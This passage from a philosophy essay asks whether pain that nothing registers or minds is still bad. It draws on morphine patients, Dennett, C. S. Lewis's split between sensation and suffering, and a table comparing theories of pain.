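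People on morphine often say their pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. Patients who have had a lobotomy, which cuts connections in the frontal lobes, say the same. Dennett explains this with two pathways. An older one through the limbic system makes pain awful, and a newer one to the cortex registers where the pain is and what it's like. Morphine acts mainly on the older one. He doesn't think this settles whether such patients have pain without aversion, or have no pain and some peculiar beliefs about it.

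C. S. Lewis, whom Salis and Brenna quote, separated two meanings of "pain" in 1940. It can mean a particular kind of sensation, such as a faint ache that one doesn't object to, or any experience that the person dislikes, which is closer to suffering. Lewis thought that every painful sensation becomes suffering above a very low intensity. The reports from morphine patients suggest that he was wrong, but they make his distinction more useful, because these patients have pain in the first sense and don't suffer from it. If that is right, pain is bad mostly because people mind it.

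What an unread state would be worth therefore depends on what one thinks pain is:

| View | Could a state that nothing reads be pain? | Would it be bad? |
|---|---|---|
| How it feels is enough | Yes | Yes, while it lasts |
| Pain is whatever kind of state normally has certain effects | Yes | Only if its badness doesn't depend on this occurrence having them |
| Each pain must have its usual effects | No | No |
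| A state must be recorded or monitored to be conscious | No | No |
| Pain is bad because the person minds it | Perhaps, as a sensation | Only if the minding is part of the state |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes | Yes, if any pain is |

Epiphenomenalists believe that experiences have no physical effects, so if they say a pain needs physical effects to be bad, they must also conclude that no pain is bad. Some could still say that a pain is bad only if it affects other experiences, if experiences can affect one another.

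For ordinary cases, the view that pain is bad because people mind it seems to me the most plausible of these, but it makes the bottom row ambiguous. An episode might include a sensation and a strong wish for it to stop, then end without affecting anything else. That would be suffering, and it's hard to see why its isolation should make it less bad. Or the episode might consist of a sensation that nothing in the person reacts to, not even by disliking it. This would be like the morphine patient's pain if the patient also didn't recognize it. The blog Conscious Entities says it takes a bold sceptic to dismiss pain on the operating table as a conceptual confusion, but it takes much less boldness to doubt that a sensation of this second kind is bad.

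Dennett reports a suggestion by the neurophysiologist Mary Brazier that some anaesthetics may work by disturbing memory so thoroughly that the patient forgets each moment as it passes. On this theory, the brain could never finish analysing the pain signal, and "a pain not recognized is no pain at all." If this is right, an amnesic drug that worked quickly enough would be an anaesthetic. Someone who forgets a pain after ten minutes has already had time to suffer from it, but losing the signal within a fraction of a second might prevent the suffering.

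The patient with the dislocated shoulder had several seconds to react, and she groaned. The nurse asked whether it hurt, but a patient on morphine might say yes without being distressed, so it would have been more useful to ask whether she wanted the doctor to stop.
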